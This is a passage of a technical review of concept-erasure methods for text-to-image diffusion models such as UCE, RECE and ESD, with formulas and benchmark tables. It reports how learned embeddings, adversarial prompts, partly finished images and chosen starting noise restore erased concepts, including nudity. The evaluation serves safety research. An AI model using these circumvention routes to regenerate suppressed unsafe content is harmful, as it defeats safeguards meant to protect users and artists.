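| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

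All six methods appear to work on ordinary prompts, but their results diverge with learned embeddings, where UCE and gradient ascent are more than 70 points apart. The two most resistant methods also make the model worse at drawing unrelated concepts, which are recognisable in only about half of the images.

Learned embeddings recovered the target about twice as often from ESD-x, which trains cross-attention, as from ESD-u. This is consistent with the structural argument. Pruning the feed-forward layers also acts on the image side, so it may come closer than UCE to removing the concept.

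A method that resists one test may not resist another. When the original model had completed slightly more of the generation before the edited model took over, recognition of the concept rose from 3.2% to 21.2% for STEREO, but only from 1.1% to 3.2% for gradient ascent. For UCE, it rose to 62.1%. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues conclude that no single test is enough, and they describe their two categories as tendencies without a sharp boundary.

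Another of their tests hides part of a picture and has the edited model fill it in. The classifier scores are less useful here because the classifier was run on the whole picture, including the part that was never hidden. They fell only from 77.7% for the unedited model to 69.1% for UCE and 61.7% for gradient ascent. CLIP scores for the filled area alone were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

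They also looked at what the models draw in place of the concept. As training progressed, gradient ascent tended to settle on one consistent substitute, while the ESD models produced varied images. They take a consistent substitute as a sign of removal, because generation is still guided toward the concept and ends at its nearest neighbour. This test can't classify UCE, whose substitute depends on the anchor the user chooses. The stronger reason to put UCE in the first category is that its edit does not change the layers that draw the concept.

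### RECE: erasing what the first edit left

*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced RECE, which is meant to make closed-form editing more thorough while keeping its speed. RECE runs UCE, computes which embedding would make the edited model produce the target's old keys and values, and erases that embedding too.

Let $c$ be the target's embedding and let $i$ run over all the key and value projections. RECE looks for the leftover embedding $c'$ that minimises

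$$\lambda \|c'\|^2 + \sum_i \| W_i^{\text{old}} c - W_i^{\text{new}} c' \|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c' = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top} W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1} \Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top} W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)\, c$$

The calculation needs the original weights, and anyone who has those could run the original model instead. A developer can use the result, the leftover embedding $c'$, as the target for the next edit. RECE redirects $c'$ to the same anchor, computes a new leftover embedding from the new matrices, and repeats.

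The factorisation of UCE's solution shows why there is something left to find. UCE replaces every matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ with $W^{\text{old}}M$, using the same $M$ in all layers. If $M$ has an inverse, the embedding $M^{-1}c$ reproduces the target's old keys and values exactly in every layer at once. In the earlier example in two dimensions, TIME with a regulariser of 0.1 redirected $(1, 0)$ towards $(0, 1)$ with

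$$W \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix still returns $(1, 0)$ for the input $(11, -10)$. That input is about 15 times as long as the original embedding, so a typed word is unlikely to produce an embedding close to it.

The penalty $\lambda\|c'\|^2$ favours shorter vectors. Gong and colleagues added it because erasing the exact leftover embeddings badly damaged images of unrelated concepts, whereas erasing a shorter vector requires a smaller change to the matrices. In the example, $\lambda = 0.1$ shrinks the leftover embedding to about $(0.50, -0.41)$, and the edited matrix then returns only about 5% of the target's old first component. In the real model, the embedding found for "nudity" with this penalty still produced nude images.

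Each round of the procedure multiplies the matrices by another $M$. As long as every $M$ has an inverse, some embedding still gives exactly the old output, however many rounds are run. In practice, though, the penalised embeddings soon stop producing the concept. For nudity, embeddings from the first three rounds produced it and later ones did not, so Gong and colleagues stopped after three rounds to avoid further damage. They used one round for painters.

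The gains over UCE are large for a method that takes only 2.2 seconds longer:

| Nudity edit | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts detected, I2P (unedited: 646) | 186 | 66 |
| Adversarial prompts that succeeded, average of three tools | 64.3% | 47.9% |
| CLIP score on COCO captions | 31.26 | 30.95 |
| FID to unedited model's images | 1.82 | 2.82 |
| Editing time | 1.2 s | 3.4 s |

The average for adversarial prompts combines tools with very different success rates. Two of the tools use the edited model's weights, and their success rate fell from about 80% to 65%. The third works without access to the model, and its rate fell from 33.1% to 13.4%.

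RECE erased Van Gogh's style more than UCE did. On prompts that named him, the LPIPS distance from the original images was 0.31 with RECE and 0.25 with UCE. RECE also changed images for other artists more (0.08 versus 0.05), though less than ESD-x did (0.26).

RECE is also limited by the word it starts from. Detections of women's body parts fell from 204 to 8, but men's fell only from 56 to 10. When Gong and colleagues generated 60 images for "nudity" with the unedited model, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male. An embedding computed to recover that response would represent mostly women, so the edit that removes it would mostly remove female nudity.

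In tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, RECE helped most against adversarial prompts, reducing recognition of the target concept from 26.8% with UCE to 7.2%. Learned embeddings and partly finished images still often brought the target back, and recognition of unrelated concepts dropped by 3.3 points. One would expect these results from a method that searches for remaining traces of the target only among text embeddings and edits only the keys and values.

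In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem, that prompts with related meanings but different words can reactivate a concept after UCE or MACE. They use a language model to write many phrasings of the concept, then train the U-Net on random mixtures of the phrasings' embeddings together with reference images. The images broaden the description of the target, but they can also teach the model to suppress things that only look like it, such as a camera when the target is a gun.

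### When blocking ordinary prompts is enough

For some uses, it is enough to block ordinary text requests for a concept, even if the model can still draw it. A painter, for example, may mainly want to stop people from generating pictures in her style by typing her name. On a website that accepts only text and keeps the model's weights private, users cannot insert a learned embedding or supply their own starting noise. Weng and colleagues themselves say that full access to an edited model is rarely realistic. On such a website, a closed-form edit blocks the common requests and does less harm to unrelated concepts than methods that remove the model's ability to draw the target.

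Another argument for accepting a limited edit applies to open models such as SD 1.4, whose original weights are already public. Even perfect removal from the edited copy would not stop a determined user from downloading the original. The edit can still help those who want a safer default, such as a school that runs the model on its own computers.

The argument is weaker when a service accepts pictures or personalised embeddings. In M-ErasureBench, inputs made with the original model, without access to the edited weights, still led a model edited with UCE to reproduce the target in 35.7% of images with learned embeddings and 95.2% with starting noise and no text. A user gains little by getting back a Van Gogh painting they supplied, but an embedding learned from several of his paintings can carry his style into new pictures.

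Editing is also less effective for themes than for names. People who want a particular celebrity usually type the name, and in EMMA's tests UCE left the celebrity recognisable in only 0.3% of images from such prompts. Sexual or violent content has no single name, and users can get it, deliberately or not, through wording that the editor never listed. Even with EMMA's direct prompts for those themes, 37.6% of UCE's images still showed the unsafe content.
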